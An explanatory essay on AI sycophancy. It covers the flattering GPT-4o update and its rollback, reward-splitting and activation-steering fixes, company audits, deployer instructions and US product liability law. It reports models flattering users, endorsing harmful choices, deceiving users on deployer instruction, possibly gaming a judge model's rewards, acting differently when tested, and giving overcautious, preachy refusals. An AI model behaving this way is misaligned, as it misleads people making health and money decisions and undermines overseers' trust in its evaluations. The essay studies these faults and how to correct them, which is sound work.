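Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the most skilled fifth of users adopt a workaround but only 2% of the rest do, and that it removes 60% of the harm for those who use it. The skilled fifth then avoids 24% of its harm, and the rest avoid 1.2%. Overall, 9.6% of users adopt the workaround, close to the one in ten in the earlier example. If everyone faces the same risk, total harm again falls by about 6%, but five sixths of the benefit now goes to the skilled fifth.

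If less skilled users also lose more before anyone applies the workaround, it does even less good. The table keeps the earlier example's assumed average loss of 20 cents per user each year but gives skilled users a smaller share of the loss.

| | Most skilled fifth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share who adopt the workaround | 40% | 2% |
| Yearly loss per person without it | 10 cents | 22.5 cents |
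| Average saving from the workaround | 2.4 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Average saving if retraining halves the harm | 5 cents | 11.25 cents |

In this version the workaround prevents only 3.5% of the total harm, because the people who use it are mostly those who needed it least. Retraining still prevents half of the harm, and most of that benefit goes to people who don't use the workaround.

Skilled users may be no safer than others, because they may use assistants more often and for bigger decisions, and so encounter more flattery. Nobody has measured how losses vary with skill, so a regulator who relies on this argument should ask for test results and complaints broken down by group.

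### What education can do

Teaching people about flattery could narrow these gaps. In the machine-learning experiment, sycophancy did much less damage to the beliefs of students who often used chatbots, even though they were no better at noticing it. *The Decision to Verify* found that people with higher chatbot literacy were better at picking out the accurate answer when the AI misled them. These findings are correlations, and frequent or more literate users may differ in other ways, but they suggest that experience helps. A school course could reach people who would never look for a workaround, and might help them with flaws that developers have not yet corrected.

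So far, short training courses have had modest results. In Koyuturk and colleagues' experiment, all 60 participants watched a video that introduced AI and mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing prompts, while 32 learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. After this training, the assistant was much less likely to repeat the second group's wrong items in the same positions than the first group's. But it carried over just as many of the second group's wrong items overall, and that group's final rankings were no more accurate. The experiment was small, and a longer course might do better.

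*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise about how developers train models. Participants scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. But they did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising when AI was trying to persuade them. Knowing how a model works and recognising its influence on you seem to be partly separate skills.

### Adults who want a supportive assistant

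Correcting the default takes something away from people who were content with it. One user in Noshin and Sultana's study had relied on ChatGPT while recovering from a traumatic childhood and called it "mom". After an update the compliments stopped, and the user felt they had lost a source of support. An adult who knowingly wants encouragement can fairly object when a regulator or a company decides it is bad for them. The evidence on inertia also supports this objection, because some people who would be happier with a warmer assistant will never find the setting.

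People misled by flattery are less able to protect themselves than people who miss the compliments. Like most of the students, they usually notice nothing wrong, so they have no reason to look for a setting. People who miss the compliments notice at once that they have gone and know what they want back. They are therefore more likely to change a setting, which favours a default that challenges doubtful claims, with a visible option for more encouragement. One of the Reddit users suggested something similar, saying that a flattering default would be acceptable if most people wanted it, provided the company was open about it and offered a clear alternative in the interface.

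## How developers correct the model, and what goes wrong

The companies, and mostly the developer, have to make assistants question doubtful claims by default. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer getting this default wrong and then correcting it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes that staff had tested separately. OpenAI released one update to users on 24 and 25 April 2025 to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

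One of the changes added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

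Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 4 points above. If the primary signal makes up 70% of the total reward and the thumbs signal 30%, the honest answer scores 0.9 points higher overall. If the split changes to 50/50, the flattering answer scores half a point higher and training starts to favour it, even though neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

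OpenAI checked the update in four ways before release. It ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users, and had expert staff try the model by hand. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The results on fixed prompts looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not call it sycophantic. OpenAI released the update anyway, and a week later called that decision wrong.

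The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this flaw because it measured whether users approved of the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to win approval. The uneasy testers were judging the model by other standards, but the company had no rule for weighing their impressions against good test results.

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. They changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flattering version for up to five days.

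OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems of personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was indirect and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected people to notice little difference. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but users misled by an assistant may stay satisfied for a long time.

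### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

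By OpenAI's own measure, these subscribers were asking for the more sycophantic model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the most recent GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. That version of GPT-4o came after the rollback. Restoring the earlier model had ended the April episode, but it had not reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy as far as OpenAI could.

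OpenAI then tried to offer the warmth in newer models. It says the protests directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. TechRadar reported fresh anger and talk of cancelling subscriptions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had started building their own versions of the model.

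The 0.1% probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the figure is a share of all users, most of them could not choose it. The figure also leaves out anyone who had already stopped using ChatGPT.

### Rollback and a new system prompt

A rollback is quick because the developer already has the old version and knows how it behaves in use. It works well for a flaw that arrived with a recent update, but it can't fix one that was in every earlier version too. Users also lose whatever the update had improved.

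Changing the system prompt is quicker still, since the developer only has to edit text. But OpenAI notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes in later training do. Users who write their own instructions against flattery get uneven results for much the same reason. A change to ChatGPT's prompt also doesn't affect other companies' products, because those companies write their own prompts. A prompt change makes sense as a stopgap, which is how OpenAI used it.

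### New training examples

A developer can change the model itself by fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour, such as conversations in which the assistant politely keeps a correct answer after the user objects. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues that used artificial examples of this kind. The models learned to keep their answers when users pushed back, but this carried over poorly to other forms of pressure.

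Good examples can even make the problem worse if they leave out the situation that causes it. Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned models on well-founded answers to questions that put no pressure on the model. Under the strongest pressure they tested, Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, kept its position on 88.7% of opinion questions before this step and only 74.1% after it. They had planned a second step that changed the rewards, and after it the figure was 95.2%.

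### Splitting the reward

For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. With a single score, however, a model can avoid agreeing with users by ignoring everything they write, including good evidence. Mohsin and colleagues therefore split sycophancy into two failures and rewarded a model separately for avoiding each.

In one example, a user asks whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The prompt includes one of two versions of the evidence. Version C favours the policy and describes a Finnish trial in which recipients reported higher well-being and were as likely to work as other people. Version C′ opposes it with estimates of its cost and of how much less people would work. The user may also apply pressure, P, by asserting that a basic income would reduce poverty. The user speaks as a student at the lowest level, as an economist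 at the next, and as a Nobel laureate who is absolutely certain at the highest.

Write π(· | P, C, Q) for the probabilities of the model's possible answers to question Q, given pressure P and evidence C, and ∅ for no pressure. The model should then have two properties:

- **Pressure independence:** π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q). Adding pressure does not change the answers.
- **Evidence responsiveness:** π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q). Replacing the evidence with opposing evidence does change them.

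A model that always opposes a basic income has the first property but not the second. The hardest test combines pressure to support the policy with evidence against it, because the model has to contradict the laureate and follow the evidence.

The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each question without pressure, as a baseline. During training, a separate model estimated how likely it was that a new answer agreed with the baseline, contradicted it or did neither. The total reward combines five terms:

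1. Pressure resistance is 1 minus the probability that the answer contradicts the baseline.
2. Context fidelity is the probability that the answer agrees with the baseline.
3. Position consistency is the probability of agreement minus the probability of contradiction. It counts only when the evidence opposes the user's opinion.
4. The agreement penalty is the probability that the answer supports the user's opinion, plus 1 if the answer hedges. The developer subtracts it from the total.
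5. Factual correctness rewards agreement with the baseline a second time, but only in mathematics and physics, where people can check that the baseline is true.

The table applies the first four terms to three possible replies to the laureate when the evidence is against a basic income. The probabilities are invented, and each term has equal weight.

| Reply | Resistance | Fidelity | Consistency | Penalty | Total |
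|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence points against it | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 2.68 |
| Both views have merit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| You are absolutely right | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.90 | −1.60 |

The vague middle reply gets a nearly full score for resistance because it never contradicts the baseline. The agreement penalty stops the model from settling on such replies.

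For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer is weighted by (R − μ)/σ, where R is its reward, μ is the average reward of the four and σ is their standard deviation. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. In an early attempt, the model began writing very short, hedging replies that all scored about the same, and training stalled. The researchers then gave no reward to replies of fewer than 60 words, among other changes.

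They then tested five trained models on SycophancyEval, an existing benchmark with forms of pressure that the training had not included. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the original models were sycophantic in 69% to 80% of cases. Training lowered each model's rate by 16 or 17 percentage points, but all five were still sycophantic in more than half of cases (53% to 64%). Asking "Are you sure?" had rarely swayed these models before training, and training reduced that effect by at most 4 points.

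Other results were weaker. Llama 3.1 was no better at resisting pressure on factual questions than before. On questions of opinion, it did slightly worse when the user had a personal stake, such as having argued for a policy for three years. On ELEPHANT, the benchmark for advice requests, training reduced validation and excessive indirectness by 11 to 18 points. It did not reduce moral sycophancy, in which the model endorses whichever side of a conflict the user is on, or the tendency to accept a user's doubtful framing.

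The results on outside benchmarks are more reliable, because most of the paper's own metrics rely on the same judging model that supplied the rewards. The trained models may partly have learned to produce answers which that model scores highly. The paper is also inconsistent about one metric, context faithfulness. The main text treats a high score as good, but an appendix treats it as a sign of ignoring the evidence. The case for splitting the reward is stronger, because removing one term mainly damaged the behaviour that term covers. For example, without the agreement penalty, hedging and automatic agreement returned, while resistance to pressure hardly changed.

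Training of this kind can therefore fail to stop a model from endorsing users' conduct in a conflict, which is the behaviour that Cheng and colleagues' experiments link to harm. An order to "reduce sycophancy" that doesn't name this behaviour could easily lead to a correction that misses it.

### Adjusting the model's activations

Activation steering intervenes more directly in a model's internal processing than retraining does, but takes less work. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can add a fixed list of numbers to these activations while the model is writing, which shifts its answers in a particular direction without changing the weights.

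*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether adjusting a model's activations can remove sycophancy without affecting honest agreement. Buchan recorded activations from a small version of Llama 3 when it was about to agree with a user and when it was about to disagree. He subtracted the average for agreement from the average for disagreement to get a direction, v. While the model generated each answer, he added αv to its activations, where α sets the strength of the adjustment.

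Buchan gave the model both sides of each topic in separate conversations to tell flattery from real agreement. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is going along with the user. On topics like this, the model agreed with 93% of statements before steering, and strong steering reduced that rate by 89%. But it also reduced agreement with well-established facts by about a fifth. The model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism.

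A conventional test would have missed this side effect because it would have covered only false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model almost always rejected those even without steering.

The side effect was worse in conversations that didn't need the correction. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to talk like a friend, which produced most of the flattery. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements that had drawn flattery before. Steering at half the earlier strength had little sycophancy left to remove, but it cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. A developer that steered the model in every conversation could do the most damage where it was already answering users honestly.

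Buchan studied one small model and one simple way of choosing the direction. The activations for flattering and factual agreement were distinguishable, but his direction affected both about equally, so a more precise method might affect one without the other. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei Chen and colleagues that traced sycophancy mainly to about 4% of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. Retraining only the relevant heads worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning and changed about one eightieth as many parameters.

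### What the companies report

In August 2025, OpenAI published unusually specific figures on sycophancy. In early A/B tests on real traffic, it was less common in the main GPT-5 model's answers than in GPT-4o's, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI gave only the relative change, so sycophancy could have fallen from about 20% of answers to 6%, or from about 2% to 0.6%. A regulator would probably judge those two results differently.

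These figures can't be compared directly with newer ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest results, because the graders, datasets and policies change. It does report improvement on a related fault, with Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add needlessly judgmental caveats.

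Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes the broad automated audit that Anthropic uses to measure sycophancy. One AI model plays the user and sets up situations for the model under test, and another grades the result. The audit covers about 1,450 scenarios, each run twice, and the grader scores every conversation on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". Sonnet 5 did better on this measure than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and gave less encouragement to users who seemed delusional.

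Anthropic averages the sycophancy score over all the scenarios, including many where flattery is unlikely to come up. It therefore advises readers to use the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often a model is sycophantic. The scores are comparable only within one audit. Anthropic changed the model that plays the user, so it could no longer compare the results with those for its more capable Claude Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 could often tell invented conversations from real ones, so it may behave somewhat differently with real users.

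MASK, a separate test in the same card, measures how often a model contradicts what it has stated to be true when a user or system prompt pressures it to. Sonnet 5 did so in 3.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 13.3%. The test doesn't cover other parts of sycophancy, such as praise or one-sided advice.

Google reports less on the subject. Its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes dramatic improvements in helpfulness and "general tone" over earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, covers unsafe content, unjustified refusals and the tone of refusals, but gives no rate of sycophancy. The tone results don't measure it, since a model can refuse in an even tone and still praise a bad business plan. Google also cautions that the card's results are not comparable with those in its earlier cards.

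All of these measurements come from the companies themselves, and each company measures something different. They give some evidence that particular models improved on their predecessors, but nobody can use them to rank the three companies or to track change from 2025 to 2026. The companies could make the two years comparable by running last year's model through this year's test and publishing both scores.

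### Overcorrection

A model that disagrees with everything would score perfectly on a test of false agreement. Real corrections are much less extreme, but they can still go too far. In Mohsin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 after training judged work very slightly more harshly when users presented it as their own.

Coldness is the more common complaint. People who tried Sonnet 5 inside Anthropic before its release found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations than Sonnet 4.6, and outside testers broadly agreed. The audit found no gain in warmth, and Anthropic says the increase in "wet blanket" replies is "potentially linked" to the reduction in sycophancy. In January 2026, OpenAI was still working on "overly cautious or preachy responses" in ChatGPT. Neither company has shown that reducing sycophancy caused these faults, and users may notice them more when the model stops complimenting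 them.

Users rate less agreeable assistants lower even when those assistants are more accurate, so a developer shouldn't take every complaint about coldness as proof of overcorrection. The developer can check by testing the model on both true and false claims. A model that rejects more false claims than before and still accepts as many true ones has become more accurate, but one that also accepts fewer true claims has only become more disagreeable.

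### Relapse

OpenAI already had a reward signal that kept sycophancy down, but the GPT-4o update accidentally weakened it and sycophancy returned. The same thing can happen whenever a developer changes its training data or rewards, which large developers do several times a year. A correction therefore needs a permanent test that every new version must pass. So OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour matters more than the rollback, which dealt with only one version.

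Customers can also push a developer back towards the flaw. The people who protested over GPT-4o influenced the next two models, and a company that tries to restore warmth can bring back some of the flattery too. Warmth and flattery are separable in principle, but the people asking for GPT-4o's manner may not have distinguished between them.

### Losing users to a flattering rival

A developer that corrects its model may fear that users will move to a competitor whose model still praises them. OpenAI quickly gave way and brought GPT-4o back, and when OpenAI withdrew it for good, some people were willing to build a replacement. Those people are probably among the users most attached to the old manner, so a correction may first drive away the users it is most meant to protect.

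The loss doesn't seem to have been large for OpenAI. Weekly ChatGPT users nearly doubled between April 2025 and February 2026, while the company moved most people to less sycophantic models. The newer models were also better in other ways, so the growth doesn't prove that users accepted the change in manner, but it does count against the claim that a large developer can't afford to make a correction. A smaller company whose main selling point is companionship has more to lose and may wait until its competitors have to make the same change.

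### A deployer that asks for flattery

Suppose a company that sells shop franchises builds an assistant on a well-corrected model and instructs it to keep applicants enthusiastic and never discourage them. The woman with the scissors shop asks it whether she can afford the franchise fee, and it tells her that successful people back themselves. Retraining the underlying model to flatter less by default may not change this answer, because the model is following the company's instructions.

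She may not be able to override those instructions either. Developers train models to rank the instructions they receive. OpenAI's models should follow OpenAI's system messages first, then the deployer's, and then the user's. This training is mostly meant to stop users from tricking a company's chatbot, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra resisted such attempts 99.99% of the time in OpenAI's tests. But it could also make an assistant keep encouraging a user who has asked for an honest opinion.

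A model's default behaviour can improve even as the model becomes easier for a deployer to misuse. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but more willing to deceive users when a deployer told it to, for example by claiming to be human or by promoting a product without revealing that it had been instructed to. Anthropic found that such behaviour was still rare and similar to that of its other models from the past year.

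To find out who should make the correction, a regulator can have the same test run on the model with and without the deployer's instructions. If the model flatters in both cases, the developer should correct it. If it flatters only with the instructions, the deployer should normally change them. But if an innocent instruction, such as a request for a friendly tone, leads the model to endorse false claims, the developer should correct the model. OpenAI's published rules require an explicit instruction before a model departs from the truth, so a model that does this is malfunctioning.

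The developer could also prevent the problem by training the model to refuse any instruction to flatter. That would stop the franchise company, but it would also break a language-learning app that praises beginners or a game with a fawning courtier. A narrower limit would let deployers ask for praise and encouragement, but not for false reassurance when a user is deciding about money or health. Only the developer can build that limit into the model, but the deployer knows what its product is for and who uses it, so both have something to correct.

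The deployer also chooses which model to use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but its help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the model remained available through the API, which connects other companies' products to OpenAI's models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had scheduled one chat version for removal from the API that month and planned to keep several others. A deployer that picks an older model for its flattering manner is responsible for that choice, but the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it.

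### Models that no one can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run their own copy. If the developer later finds that the model is sycophantic, it can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it can't change or withdraw the existing copies. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, so it has more reason to test thoroughly before release.

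Anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to correct its flaws. Mohsin and colleagues did not work for the companies that trained Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, but they could retrain all of them because the weights were public. The retrained models still often accepted a user's wrong answer. A small company may find it easier to switch to a better model than to retrain the one it has. A company that wants a more flattering companion can also train a corrected model to flatter again.

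If the public uses a copy of the model through a product, a regulator can usually order the company hosting that copy to correct the flaw. That company can replace the model, retrain it or change its instructions, even if it had no part in causing the flaw. The original developer can help by publishing its test results and a corrected version, and by telling known users about the flaw. Someone who runs the model privately on a laptop has to install the corrected version themselves, because no company hosts it for them.

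## Applying the law of defective products

A developer may delay correcting a flaw it knows how to fix, because retraining costs money and many users like the flattery. Product liability law gives developers a reason to correct such flaws by making them pay for injuries their products cause. In the United States, judges have built most of this law state by state. Many draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement does not bind courts, and California, where many of the people suing OpenAI have filed, departs from it on several points.

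Product liability covers injury to people and damage to their property. The woman with the scissors shop lost only money, so under the usual rule she has no product liability claim, however bad the advice was. A hypothetical medical case fits the law better. A man with an irregular heartbeat takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes. He tells an assistant that he feels fine, hates the pills and thinks he can stop. The assistant replies that nobody knows his body better than he does. He stops taking them and has a stroke a month later.

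### Product or service

A company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful, which lawyers call strict liability. A company that provides a service usually owes compensation only if it was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. The man's lawyer would therefore want the assistant to count as a product. Section 19 of the Restatement defines products mainly as physical goods. It also includes things such as electricity when people buy and use them in much the same way as physical goods, but it excludes services. A program that people use through a website could count as either a product or a service.

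An assistant also resembles a book, and courts have been reluctant to apply product law to books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not liable under product law. The judges contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too. An assistant is software, but it harms people through what it writes, as the encyclopedia did.

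The best-known decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was a service. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the federal judge in Florida treated it as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features. The judge did not treat the ideas expressed in the conversations as a product. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

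Judges have disagreed about how the law of defective products applies to social media. In 2023, one California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". That same year, Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees a large group of addiction lawsuits in Los Angeles, also held that social media platforms are not products, but she let the negligence claims go ahead. A federal judge in California considered whether each disputed feature worked like a product. In its court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service".

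If the man lost this argument, he could still claim that a careful developer would have tested for the habit and corrected it. As described below, a jury in Judge Kuhl's court found Meta and YouTube negligent without anyone having to classify Instagram as a product.

If one company trains the model and another builds the assistant, both may be liable. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. Suppose a pharmacy chain takes a sound model and instructs it to keep customers happy above all else. The chain, not the developer, would normally be liable for the result. If the model flatters patients without any such instruction, the man could sue the developer too. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a claim against Google as a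 component supplier to proceed.

### Two tests for a defective design

A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product, so the man has to allege a tendency in the assistant's answers rather than one unlucky answer. He might say that it endorses patients' plans to give up necessary treatment when they sound keen. The usual test, which compares its answers with and without the patient's opinion in the question, would show whether it does.

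The California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) would then give him two ways to prove a defect. One is to show that the assistant, when used in a foreseeable way, was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court reserved this consumer-expectations test for dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

The test suits some kinds of flattery better than others. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that an assistant shouldn't encourage a sick person to stop essential medication. They would find it harder to say how firmly it should challenge a user's side of a quarrel, and many would not see that as a safety matter. A developer would add that it tells users to check important information. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called flattering assistants objective evidently expected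 impartial advice.

His other option is a risk-benefit test, a relative of the Hand formula. Jurors weigh five factors, and each side would have something to say about all of them:

| Factor | For the man | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| How grave the danger is | A stroke can disable or kill | Most flattery does little harm |
| How likely it is | Models often endorse harmful conduct in tests | Nobody has measured how often serious injury follows |
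| Whether a safer design was feasible | OpenAI made GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o | GPT-5 came later and differed in many other ways |
| What it would cost | The developer can spread the cost over millions of users | It has to repeat the work for new models |
| What users would lose | A model can become less sycophantic and stay accurate | Users may find it cold and trust it less |

Under the Restatement, the man would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed and that leaving it out made the assistant unreasonably dangerous. He would have less to prove in California. Once he showed that the design caused his injury, the developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

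Even in California, he would be wise to name a specific alternative. If an update introduced the flaw, the previous version is a strong candidate, because the developer had already built it and millions of people had used it. If the flaw is older, he might point to different training or a competitor's model. The alternative has to address the behaviour that injured him. For example, Mohsin and colleagues' training would be weak evidence in a case about a personal conflict, because it did not stop models from siding with users in such conflicts.

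A jury may not be allowed to hear that a developer later corrected its assistant. Federal courts exclude later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, though a claimant can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. California's courts exclude them as proof of negligence but, since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), admit them in strict liability claims. In California, whether an assistant counts as a product could therefore decide whether jurors learn that the developer fixed it. Courts exclude such evidence to avoid discouraging repairs, but the *Ault* court thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case.

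### Why a warning is rarely enough

Adding a notice that the assistant may be too agreeable would be much cheaper for developers than redesigning it. But under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement, a developer that can reasonably remove a danger by redesigning the product should generally do so rather than issue a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. The standard example is a machine with an exposed blade, where a guard protects workers better than a sign because workers get tired and distracted.

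Most of the danger of flattery seems to remain after a warning. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, warning banners had little effect on people's judgment. The man could cite this to argue that a notice is no substitute for retraining.

The same result would hurt him if he also sued for failure to warn. He would normally have to show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, and the developer could reply that such warnings hardly change what people do. A more specific warning might have worked better than a banner. If the assistant had told him at that moment that stopping the drug could cause a stroke, he might have called his doctor. But an assistant that reliably gives that warning has already stopped flattering him about his medication, so adding the warning would be much the same as redesigning the assistant.

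The Los Angeles jury answered yes to all the questions about YouTube's warnings listed by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents plaintiffs in social media cases. Jurors found, among other things, that YouTube knew users would not realise the danger, that a reasonable platform would have warned them, and that YouTube's failure to warn was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A developer that has published research on its assistant's flattery would find it difficult to deny knowing about the danger. It could argue that publication was itself a kind of warning, although few users read system cards.

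### Duties after release

A developer may learn of a flaw only once people are using the model. Section 10 of the Restatement requires a seller to warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Courts consider four things:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- whether it can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it
- whether a warning can reach them in a form they can act on
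- whether the risk is large enough to justify the effort

The developer of a hosted assistant can easily meet the practical conditions, because it has its users' accounts and can put a message on their screens.

Section 11 is much more lenient about recalls. A seller has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. The American Law Institute was largely concerned about cost. Manufacturers keep improving their products, and it would be enormously expensive if they had to find and replace everything they had already sold after each improvement.

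That reasoning makes little sense for ChatGPT, as OpenAI's quick rollback of GPT-4o showed. A claimant could also argue that the rules on recalls don't apply, because the company supplies the model afresh every time someone uses it. On that view, a developer that keeps running the same version after learning of a serious flaw is knowingly distributing a defective product. Courts have yet to settle this. Either way, California juries can find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product after learning that it is dangerous.

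The old rules fit open-weight models better, because the developer can warn companies that use the model but can't recall their copies. If one of those companies keeps offering the model to the public after the warning, an injured user would have a strong case against the company.

### Cause and the user's share of the fault

To succeed, the man must show that the flattery probably caused his stroke, meaning that he would probably have kept taking the pills if the assistant had given a better answer. Statistics alone may not prove this. Suppose 2 in 100 patients like him would stop taking their pills after talking to a well-corrected assistant, and 3 in 100 after talking to the flattering one. Of those who stopped after talking to the flattering assistant, one in three did so because of the flattery. Civil courts generally require a probability above one half, so all of them would lose without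 other evidence, even though the company caused a third of their injuries. For any of them to win on statistics alone, the flattering version would have to more than double the risk.

Conversation logs can improve his chances. If he wrote that he would call his doctor in the morning, and later that the assistant had talked him out of it, a jury could reasonably conclude that the answer changed his decision. Records can also defeat a case. Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial* reports that the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles social media case dropped his claims against Meta without payment. Meta said that he had averaged less than 10 minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram.

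The developer would also argue that the man should have asked his doctor. His lawyer would answer that he trusted the assistant because the defect made it sound confident without grounds. If the jury found him partly at fault, California law would reduce his compensation, even in a strict liability case. With losses of $1 million and a 30% share of the fault, he would receive $700,000. In many other states, he would receive nothing once his share reached or passed half.

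Suicide raises harder questions of cause. Courts traditionally treated it as a separate act that broke the link between a defendant's negligence and the death. They have made exceptions, for instance where the negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. When a user attacks someone else, the company can blame the attacker. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

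### Protected speech, Section 230 and opaque models

Developers can argue that an assistant's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that users have a right to receive them. In *Garcia*, the judge let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. If a higher court decides that it is, claimants would face a serious obstacle, because a judgment that an assistant was too encouraging penalises a company for the content and tone of what it published.

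Social media plaintiffs have largely avoided this problem by suing over features such as endless scrolling. Judge Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. The man can't make that argument about an assistant, because its words misled him.

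He could direct his claim at the training instead. Rewarding an assistant for thumbs-up clicks is a design choice that a company makes before any conversation, and it expresses no opinion about blood thinners. The US Supreme Court left some room for this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It held that platforms express themselves when they select posts under their own content rules, but it did not decide about algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. The developer would reply that it trains its assistant according to a published set of values, which looks much more like editing. His best answer may be to keep the claim narrow. Doctors are already liable for bad advice, even though advice is speech, and a duty not to falsely reassure patients would leave an assistant free to discuss almost anything.

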